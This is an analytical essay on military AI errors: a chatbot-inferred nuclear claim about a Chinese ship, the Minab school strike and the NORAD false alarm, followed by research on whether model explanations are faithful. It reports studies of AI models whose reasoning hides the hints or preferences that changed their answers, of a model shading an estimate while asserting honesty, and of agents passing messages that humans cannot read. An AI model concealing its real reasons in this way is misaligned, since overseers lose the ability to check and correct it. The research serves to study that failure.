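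One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a judgement about how China would have reacted, and Perfil points out that the public evidence is not enough to show whether it is correct.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told the Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", which neither confirms nor denies the story. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, who are departmental watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes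 that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened. On this evidence, a false report probably led to real preparations, but the account of how close the boarding came relies on the word of two or three people.

### The school in Minab

In late February 2026 an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200, and by one estimate 120 of them were children. Officials caught the false claim in the ship report just before the boarding. At Minab, an analyst had noticed the truth years earlier, but it apparently never reached the people who chose the targets.

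According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States had classified a building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

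Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officers and others who blamed the humans who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound. The compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, and had probably been on a list that the United States built up over decades. In their account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The three senators' letter, by contrast, cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

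The military used AI to choose targets in this war. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans had approved the strike.

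These accounts are compatible. People made the classification and failed to correct it, and Maven may then have passed it on, ranked it or included it in a summary. Nobody has published the record that would show whether it did. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude. The evidence supports Albergotti's sources on where the error began, but it does not rule out that software played a part afterwards.

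Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. He is probably right about software instructed to search the internet. But even software that reads text accurately would repeat the wrong entry if it worked only from the target database.

Accounts also conflict over what commanders knew. The Los Angeles Times found that the 2019 note never reached them. According to an earlier CNN story, relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Report, commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Both could be true if one warning concerned this building and another concerned the age of the data in general. In that case, linking the databases would have helped, but a commander in a hurry could still have ignored the result.

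The official findings so far are preliminary. People briefed on them told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target and were still waiting for an answer when Air Force Times reported on it. In September the senators were still citing press accounts.

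The Pentagon has not publicly described a specific fix to Maven in response to Minab, and the system has since spread to every Marine command. Some targeting experts want databases to be connected and automatically compared with services such as Google Maps, with oddities flagged for a person to examine. The Decoder sees a Pentagon initiative on AI agents as a move in that direction.

### NORAD, 9 November 1979

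Data that are accurate in their proper place can also cause an error when they appear somewhere else. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack on North America. So did screens at the Pentagon, its alternate command post and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

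The attack seemed real for about six minutes. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Missile crews went on higher alert.

The missiles came from a test scenario whose data had got into the live warning system. People who write these scenarios use realistic numbers of missiles and flight paths so that the exercise is useful training. Because the screen did not mark the tracks as simulated, nobody could have told them from real missiles by studying it more carefully.

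Officers contacted the warning sites and checked the raw data from satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. They could use this data to determine whether the warning was real because the test data had entered the system downstream of the sensors. NORAD later built a separate facility to run tests away from the live system.

Displays at four command centres showed the same attack, so an officer who telephoned another centre would have received confirmation. But all four displays drew on the same computer system, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real.

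### One source, three reports

Intelligence staffs call this false corroboration, when several reports appear to confirm one another but share an origin. Bayes' theorem shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that a staff sees a 5% chance that a ship is carrying weapons components. A report then arrives that is four times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. This factor of four is the report's likelihood ratio. The theorem has a simple form for odds:

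odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. One report multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, making them 64 to 19, which is a probability of 64/83, or about 77%.

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have arrived whether the claim was true or false. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 17%. A commander who mistakes the copies for independent reports will believe the ship is probably carrying weapons components when the odds are nearly five to one against it.

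In practice the commander rarely knows which case applies. Suppose that a source issues such a report 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, which gives the ratio of four. If there is a 10% chance that all three reports share one source, the probability of receiving all three is

- 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.541 if the claim is true
- 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.027 if the claim is false

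The ratio between them is about 20, and the probability that the claim is true comes to only 51%.

| What the staff has | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One report | 17% |
| Three reports, certainly independent | 77% |
| Three reports, 10% chance of a shared source | 51% |
| Three reports, 50% chance of a shared source | 25% |
| Three reports, certainly copies | 17% |

Even a small suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence from three agreeing reports, because three independent sources would all be wrong only 8 times in 1,000, while a single source and two copies of it would all be wrong 200 times in 1,000. When three reports agree on something false, they usually have a common origin. Checking for a common origin can be more useful than getting a fourth report.

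Language models can give separate reports a common origin that is hard to see. Two analysts in different commands may ask differently named tools the same question and get the same wrong answer because both tools run on the same model. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, agreement between an internal tool and a commercial one is weak confirmation. Also, if one headquarters puts an analyst's ship claim in its daily summary and a chatbot later retrieves that summary, the analyst may mistake it for a second source.

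Press coverage of the ship followed the same pattern. Outlets in several countries, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), took the story from CNN, so they count as one report for the central claim. CNN's sources described components for a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline changed this to "nuclear arms on board". Even CNN's four sources may not be fully independent, since they could have taken part in the episode or could all have read the same internal account.

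### What the checks would have caught, and the time they take

Labeling each claim with its source would probably have exposed the error in the ship report before the analyst sent it on. If the labels had separated the words of the manifest, the content of the intercepts and the chatbot's inference from them, a reader would have seen that the nuclear components appeared only in the inference. Labeling a handful of claims this way takes minutes, and the intelligence directive that defines "likely" already requires analysts to distinguish what their sources report from their own conclusions.

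A label on the whole document, such as "prepared with AI", would help much less than labels on single claims. So many people now use GenAI.mil that such a label would soon appear on a large share of reports, and readers would stop noticing it. Labels on single claims can disappear when a language model rewrites the text, which is how the analyst used AI the second time. The software that formats a report therefore has to carry the labels over unchanged, and someone has to test that it does.

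Marking every simulated track and having live displays reject marked tracks would have prevented the NORAD alarm. Engineers have to build this safeguard beforehand, but it takes no time in a crisis. At Minab, a label on the target file could have shown the date of the newest image used. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, and a reviewer who saw that date would have had an obvious reason to request a new image. The label would not have shown the 2019 note, which reviewers could have seen only through a link between the databases.

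A source check, in which someone goes back to the original data, ended both the ship operation and the NORAD alarm. NORAD's check took about six minutes, a fifth of the roughly half hour a missile from the Soviet Union needed to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have left much less time. Officials had far more time with the ship and could check the manifest before any aircraft took off. A cargo ship at 14 knots covers 14 nautical miles in an hour, and a boarding can wait that long unless the ship is about to enter a port or another state's waters.

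Target vetting is a narrower procedure in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. It is meant for targets like the compound at Minab, not for missile warnings. American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Albergotti describes another human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who see something odd can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images, but nobody has said whether they did so for Minab.

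Vetting would have saved the school only if the vetters had used newer sources than the database. The building had already passed several reviews, and another review of the same old file would have failed for the same reason. Recent images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources named the school.

The time needed to recheck targets depends on how many there are. If each takes an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 63 analysts working an eight-hour shift. The Pentagon may not have that many available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. But buildings do not move, and analysts could have done most of this work in the years when the target was on a list. Automatically comparing targets with public maps would reduce the work further.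 If the software flagged one target in 20, analysts would need 25 hours to check the flagged ones. The remaining risk would be errors among the 950 targets that the software passed. There is no time for these checks when a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, so a commander has to accept more uncertainty or not fire.

These checks happen reliably only if somebody requires them. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their outputs. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit published in October 2026, in which three of ten officials in charge of military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

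### Careless analysts and stale data before AI

None of this is new. Target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have protected the embassy did not have its current address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. No language model was involved, yet the case closely resembles Minab.

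The reply is largely right about Minab. On present evidence, an old entry, a misplaced note and a review that missed both were enough to cause the strike. Banning AI from targeting would not have fixed any of these errors, and a well-directed software search might have saved the children.

That argument is less convincing in the case of the Chinese ship. Analysts have always been able to misread a manifest, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reasonably notes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. But an analyst who invents a nuclear shipment without AI has to write the inference down, and may notice while doing so that no source supports it. Here, the chatbot supplied the inference. One of CNN's sources said such mistakes had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several thought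 younger analysts were especially ready to trust the tools. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton business school research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results.

Speed can also let more errors through, even if the software is more accurate than the people it helps. Suppose 100 analysts each write two reports a day and 2% of the reports contain a serious error, which makes four bad reports a day. With AI, each analyst writes ten reports a day and the error rate halves, so there are ten bad reports among 1,000. If the staff who check reports can still check only 200 a day, they see one in five, and on average eight of the ten bad reports go out unchecked.

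## Can a machine's reasons and messages be translated into human language?

Staff who can check only one report in five would work faster if the software gave reasons for its conclusions, because a reason often points to something an officer can look up. The stated reason helps only if it actually determined the output.

Suppose a decision-support system recommends sending a supply convoy by the northern of two roads. It estimates a 70% chance of arriving by dawn on that road, against 62% on the southern road. There are four main ways to explain this recommendation.

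### Four explanations of one recommendation

Engineers can find out which inputs mattered by removing them one at a time and running the software again. Suppose that without a report of damage to the southern bridge, the southern road's score rises to 75%. The report evidently determined the recommendation, so the staff know what to verify. The method can't show whether the bridge is damaged, and it can miss inputs that mattered. If two reports describe the same damage, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so each appears to have had no influence. Removing inputs in combination solves this, but 20 inputs have about a million combinations, so engineers can try only a sample.

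Software can also show the past cases that most resemble the present one, such as ten earlier convoys on similar roads. Officers may notice at once that all ten ran in summer, while the pass on the current route is full of snow. But the software picks the cases by its own measure of similarity, and they may have had no influence on its recommendation. A display that always shows ten cases can also hide that none of them closely resembles the present one.

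A staff short of time may get more from knowing what change would alter the software's answer. If the software would switch to the southern road once the bridge could carry 40-tonne trucks, the commander can send an engineer to inspect the bridge. This kind of explanation comes from running the software again with a change, so it is reliable only for the change that someone tried. The software might also switch because of something that should not matter, such as the order of the roads in a list.

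A language model can write a rationale for its recommendation, for example, that the northern road avoids the damaged bridge and offers better cover. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and an officer can check both claims. But even if both are true, they may not be why the model recommended that road. It might have written an equally fluent case for the southern road if a document had mentioned that the general preferred it.

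### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a common definition of faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness is different from truth. If the software relied on a two-year-old report about the bridge, a faithful explanation would cite that report, and an officer could see the problem. An unfaithful explanation might leave out the report and make only true statements about cover and road width.

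Nobody can observe all of a model's reasoning, so researchers usually put a hint in a question and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic ran an influential version of this experiment in 2025, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

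Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, with no strong link to model size.

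The reasoning acknowledged the stolen key in 79% of cases, but acknowledged the answer the system had supposedly given earlier in only about a third. This is a concern for staffs who have long conversations with a system. If it recommended the northern road in the morning, that answer may influence its recommendation in the afternoon, and the reasoning may not mention it.

The percentages are rough. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge (another language model) used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. A headquarters therefore can't apply a published rate to its own system.

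Officers may also see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55%, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 12% they appeared in neither. Anyone buying a system for a headquarters should therefore ask for the reasoning text, although companies that keep their models' weights private often provide only a summary of it.

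In a real headquarters, a hint about the user's preferences is more likely to arrive in an email that the software retrieves than in the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with public weights on 5,100 prompts, nearly all of which contained such a hint, for example about the user's political views. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had returned. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

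For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to state a decision to follow the preference when it came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less likely to state the decision when the model had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues calculate how often a preference influences answers without any such statement:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

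If half of a system's answers follow a preference, and the reasoning mentions it in 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of all answers follow the preference without disclosing it. Instructing the models to name the sources of relevant information narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence between messages and tools for seven of the 15 models. In some cases, the gap narrowed only because undisclosed influence from the user's own message increased.

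This experiment is more relevant than one with a Stanford professor to a system like Maven, which works through millions of pages. An email saying that the general wants to keep the southern road free could determine the system's recommendation, even if its written reasoning refers only to bridges.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models also often ignore crude hints, so hint tests reveal less about them. The paper used sets of prompts that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. In one task, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes. One version of the prompt stated that an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and the other stated that an estimate below it would.

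Most models' estimates shifted in favour of the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows one estimate falling in steps from 54 million to 36 million, just below a threshold of 40 million, with repeated assurances of honesty. The reasoning of Qwen models, by contrast, often contained statements that they were aiming for the donation. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models and many of the biases were small.

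A staff can use this method without access to a model's internals. It can submit the convoy request many times in two versions, changing only which road the general is said to prefer, and compare the recommendations. If they differ consistently, the preference influences them, whatever rationale the model gives. However, someone has to think of an influence before the staff can test for it.

Asking the system afterwards why it gave an answer can be even less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasons directly into the reasoning text of three models. For a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for instance, they inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The insertions reduced how often Einstein and similarly obvious items in other lists appeared,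 from more than 99% of the time to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. This shows that reasoning text can affect answers.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The three models gave the inserted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of their replies when it was plausible, and in 1%, 5% and 18% when it was absurd (a hatred of humans). They often gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. The researchers seem to have asked the question after every run, even when the item was on the list, which would make some of these rates too low. That can't explain much of the result for the smallest model, which rarely listed the item and still almost never gave the absurd reason. Other researchers have found that models can write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something harmful, so such reasoning doesn't prove that a system is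 safe.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, because any short written explanation of an enormous calculation leaves things out. To test whether reasoning that omitted a hint still contributed to the answer, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and ran the model again. In many of their settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%.

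Zaman and Srivastava also had the models generate their reasoning repeatedly. With a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts made little difference. Their main tests used small models, but they report that the findings also hold for larger ones.

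Hint tests alone can't show that stated reasons are false, but an omission can mislead a commander as badly as a falsehood. If a rationale correctly describes the bridge and the cover but omits the email about the general's preference, the general may take the recommendation for independent support when it partly repeats his own opinion. The results from repeated attempts also suggest an easy precaution, which is to generate the rationale 16 times and look for any reason that appears in only one or two versions.

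### Reading a model's internal numbers

Researchers can examine a model's internal representation, the numbers from which it computes its next word, instead of relying on its written reasons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later. The result for a single prompt would partly reflect that particular text, so they averaged it over a thousand prompts.

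The average is a matrix, J, which converts the numbers at a given layer, h, into an approximation of their effect at the last layer. The model's own output table, W, then turns these into scores for words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The top-ranked words are those the model is, on average, disposed to output, even if it doesn't output them in this case. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model output only the sentence.

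Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing these representations changed the answer. They asked the model to think of a sport and replaced its internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five candidates 88% of the time. They then split the model's fuller representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the rest in 5%, even though the readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

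This is better evidence than a written rationale, because when the researchers changed the representation, the answer changed too. It is still far from an explanation that a commander could use, because the basic method finds only single words. If "ambush" ranked high while the convoy rationale discussed only fuel, an officer would have good reason to ask questions, but wouldn't know which road the word referred to or whether the model had rated an ambush as likely. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part of a model's processing to thoughts that people can describe, and the rest, which is most of it, to the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

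The method also requires access to the model's weights. A force that uses a commercial model needs the company's cooperation, and it will rarely be able to get the weights of an enemy's model.

### Messages between machines

Machines that learn to cooperate by trial and error may communicate in strings of numbers that no person designed. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies simulated agents whose messages were each 64 numbers long. Ordinary translation software learns from texts available in both languages, but there are none for these messages. In slides about the work, Andreas and colleagues give three reasons to translate them: to work with the machines, to diagnose their errors and to learn from their solutions.

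Their criterion is that a machine message and a human phrase match when they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Let a be a possible situation of the sender, b what the listener already knows, and z the message. The listener's belief, β, follows from Bayes' theorem:

β(z, b) = P(a | z, b) = P(z | a) P(a, b) / Σ P(z | a′) P(a′, b)

The sum runs over every possible situation a′. In words, the listener considers a situation more probable if the sender often uses the message in it and if it was probable to begin with. The gap between the beliefs from two messages, z and z′, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

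D = Σ β(z, b) × ln[β(z, b) / β(z′, b)]

This sum runs over the sender's situations, and D is zero when the beliefs are identical. The final score, q(z, z′), averages D over the circumstances in which both messages are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose two drones are searching together for a missing aircrew, who are equally likely to be on a ridge, in a valley or on the coast. Drone A spots a flare and sends drone B a string of numbers. According to its logs, A sends this string in 80% of cases when the flare is on the ridge, 10% when it is in the valley and 10% when it is on the coast. Human pilots on similar searches say "high ground" in 70% of ridge cases, 20% of valley cases and 10% of coast cases. They say "inland" in 90%, 90% and 20%, respectively. For each message, dividing each percentage by the sum of all three gives the probability a listener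 would assign to that location.

| Message | Ridge | Valley | Coast | Gap from A's message (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A's numbers | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| "High ground" | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.04 |
| "Inland" | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.31 |

For "high ground", the calculation is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.04. If drone B has already searched the ridge and ruled it out, the gaps become 0.06 for "high ground" and 0.26 for "inland". "High ground" is closer in both circumstances, so it is the better translation however often each one occurs. A person who hears it will still be a little less sure of the ridge than drone B would be.

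Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on how much such differences can reduce a listener's success. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a listener who makes the best use of a translated message scores at most √(2q) lower on average than one who understands the original. When q is 0.06, that limit is about 0.35, or 35 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. The actual loss can be much smaller, and in this example it is zero because both messages send the listener to the ridge first.

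A translator could instead match messages by the actions they produce, but this sometimes requires a false translation. In one example, the only phrase that makes the listener pull the correct lever describes a hexagon as having few sides. Such a translation would be acceptable to an officer who only wanted drone B to fly the right way, but not to one who wanted to know what drone A had seen.

The method worked well when the agents had to describe colours. It did much worse in a driving game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection. The test was to guess which of two situations a message came from. A simulated human listener given English translations of machine messages was right 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from chance. The same listener scored 77% with messages from people, and a machine listener scored 85% with messages from other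 machines. The translator also needs records of what the sender perceived when it sent each message. A force can log this for its own drones, but not for an enemy's drones when it intercepts their transmissions.

Engineers can also pass one language model's internal numbers directly to another, without converting them to text. This can save the time needed to write and read text, but it leaves no message for an officer or an investigator to read. The belief criterion would still apply in principle, but to use it, someone would have to estimate how often a model produces each pattern of numbers across a vast range of situations, rather than the three in the drone example.

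### Should a commander follow a plan that nobody can explain?

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the most creative machine strategies will be the hardest for commanders to understand. Software that learns by playing against itself can explore options that no person has considered. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but the move proved pivotal. A commander who accepts only plans that make sense to the staff would reject such a move and might lose to an enemy who would accept it.

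Hill and Blair add that an explanation written after the fact may be as comforting and inaccurate as a parent's story about Santa Claus. The experiments with inserted reasons support this claim. Hill and Blair would rather build trust through testing and cross-checks, as artillery units do when they fire only if independent calculations agree. Several separately developed AI systems would analyse the same problem. If the systems agreed on a plan, it would go to the commander, and if they didn't, people would investigate.

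Those who require explanations can reply that people came to trust AlphaGo under conditions that war doesn't offer. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games, whereas a campaign happens only once. An explanation also lets a commander spot a false premise before anyone acts on it. If a plan depends on a bridge that collapsed an hour ago, its success in past simulations is no help. Commanders must also judge whether an attack is lawful, which requires knowing why the system proposed the target.

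Hill and Blair's main historical example partly supports the opposing view. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant decided to abandon his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman considered the plan reckless but obeyed, and the city fell. However, Sherman understood the plan well enough to say what was dangerous about it, and he knew Grant.

Their cross-check also works better for artillery than for strategy. Two crews who calculate a trajectory are solving the same physics problem, which has a right answer. AI systems that learned from the same war games may agree because they share an error. An original plan is also, almost by definition, one that the other systems did not propose. The cross-check would flag a military equivalent of AlphaGo's move as a disagreement and pass it to people, who would need an explanation to settle it. It would make more sense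 for the other systems to try to defeat the proposed plan in simulation.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the question of how the software found a plan with the question of why the plan should work. Hill and Blair are probably right that the first question will often have no useful answer. A commander can do without one, just as an engineer can check a bridge design without knowing how the designer thought of it. The staff can still list what the plan assumes about roads, supplies and the enemy, and check each assumption against sources other than the software. For convoy routes, a good test record can replace much of this work, because after several hundred convoys a headquarters will know how often predictions given a 70% probability proved right. No such record will exist for a campaign such as Vicksburg, so checking the assumptions is indispensable there.

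## Do explanations help officers judge a recommendation?

An explanation should help officers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers have often instead measured how many recommendations people accept, which is easier to measure.

### Why a higher acceptance rate can be misleading

Suppose a decision-support system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound. Officers who can't tell which are sound, and who accept 60% of all recommendations, will accept 12 unsound ones. The headquarters then adds explanations, and acceptance rises. If the explanations only make the officers trust the system more, so that they accept 80% of all recommendations, they will accept 16 unsound ones. If the explanations help them accept 80% of the sound recommendations but only 30% of the unsound ones, they will accept six unsound ones.

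| What officers accept | Sound (of 80) | Unsound (of 20) | Share of accepted that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of everything | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 80% of everything | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 80% of sound, 30% of unsound | 64 | 6 | 91% |

A simple measure of judgement is

well-placed reliance = share of sound recommendations accepted − share of unsound ones accepted

This measure is 0 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the third. It is 0 for officers who accept everything or reject everything, and 1 for officers who never make a mistake. None of this can be seen from the overall acceptance rate, which is 70% in the third row, between the other two.

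The measure leaves out how much harm each mistake does. The officers in the third row approved 64 sound strikes and 6 unsound ones. If one unsound strike does as much harm as 11 sound ones do good, even these officers do slightly more harm than good, since 6 × 11 is 66. Researchers also need to know which recommendations were unsound. That is easy to establish for drawings of aircraft but very hard for air strikes.

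### An experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, came unusually close to real targeting work. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes, using information about the target from either the replica or human intelligence officers.

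Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information eliminated the difference. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the explanation consisted of three pieces of source data for each strike, which is more useful than a written rationale because an officer can check source data.

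The researchers found no automation bias, but their comparison of a machine with an officer can only show which source participants trusted more, not whether they trusted either too much. If participants approved 90% of strikes based on an officer's information and 85% based on a machine's (invented figures), the experiment would show algorithm aversion even though hardly anyone questioned either source.

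It is also unclear how the explanations removed the difference. Participants may have approved more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the officers'. Even if they approved more of the machine's, the extra strikes could have been mostly sound, as in the table's third row, or a mixture of sound and unsound ones, as in its second. Participants may also have been right to hesitate over a machine's strike in a crowded area, and too ready to believe the human officer.

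The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If that is right, part of the decision did not depend on the evidence on the screen, and better explanations might not change that part. Shereshevsky himself calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

### The reports about Lavender

The experiment seems to contradict press reports from the war in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft, an Israeli AI system called Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. *Black Box Warfare* cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. +972 Magazine, which broke the story in 2024, reported that operators used this time mainly to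 confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military said +972 had exaggerated Lavender's role. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept.

Their argument might explain the conflict even if the reports were right. Suppose a commander orders that anyone who scores above a certain number be treated as a militant. An operator who approves one of these names in 20 seconds may be obeying the order rather than deferring to the machine. Kahn and colleagues recognise the general danger that, if a military's procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, people will make bad decisions without any bias of their own. An experiment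 in which each participant is free to refuse would not detect this problem.

Rules can also override hesitation about collateral damage, where the experiment found the most aversion. The NZ Herald quotes a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the Gaza war the number rose to about 15 for a low-level militant, according to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies. The military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. Two people told the newspaper that software estimated how many civilians a raid might harm by analysing drone footage and mobile phone signals. An officer who would hesitate at a high estimate might go ahead because a second system had produced a low one.

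Other differences between a survey and a war could matter. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so nobody dies because of a participant's answer. Participants may also be more careful because researchers are watching, as another of Schneier's readers suggested.

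Combat usually allows less time as well. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit a target about every three minutes on average. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the Air Force's goal is 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Even with many people working in parallel, a staff that must keep up that pace has little chance to read explanations.

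Someone who approves targets all day also gets used to the system being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in a short experiment don't have time to get used to a system in this way.

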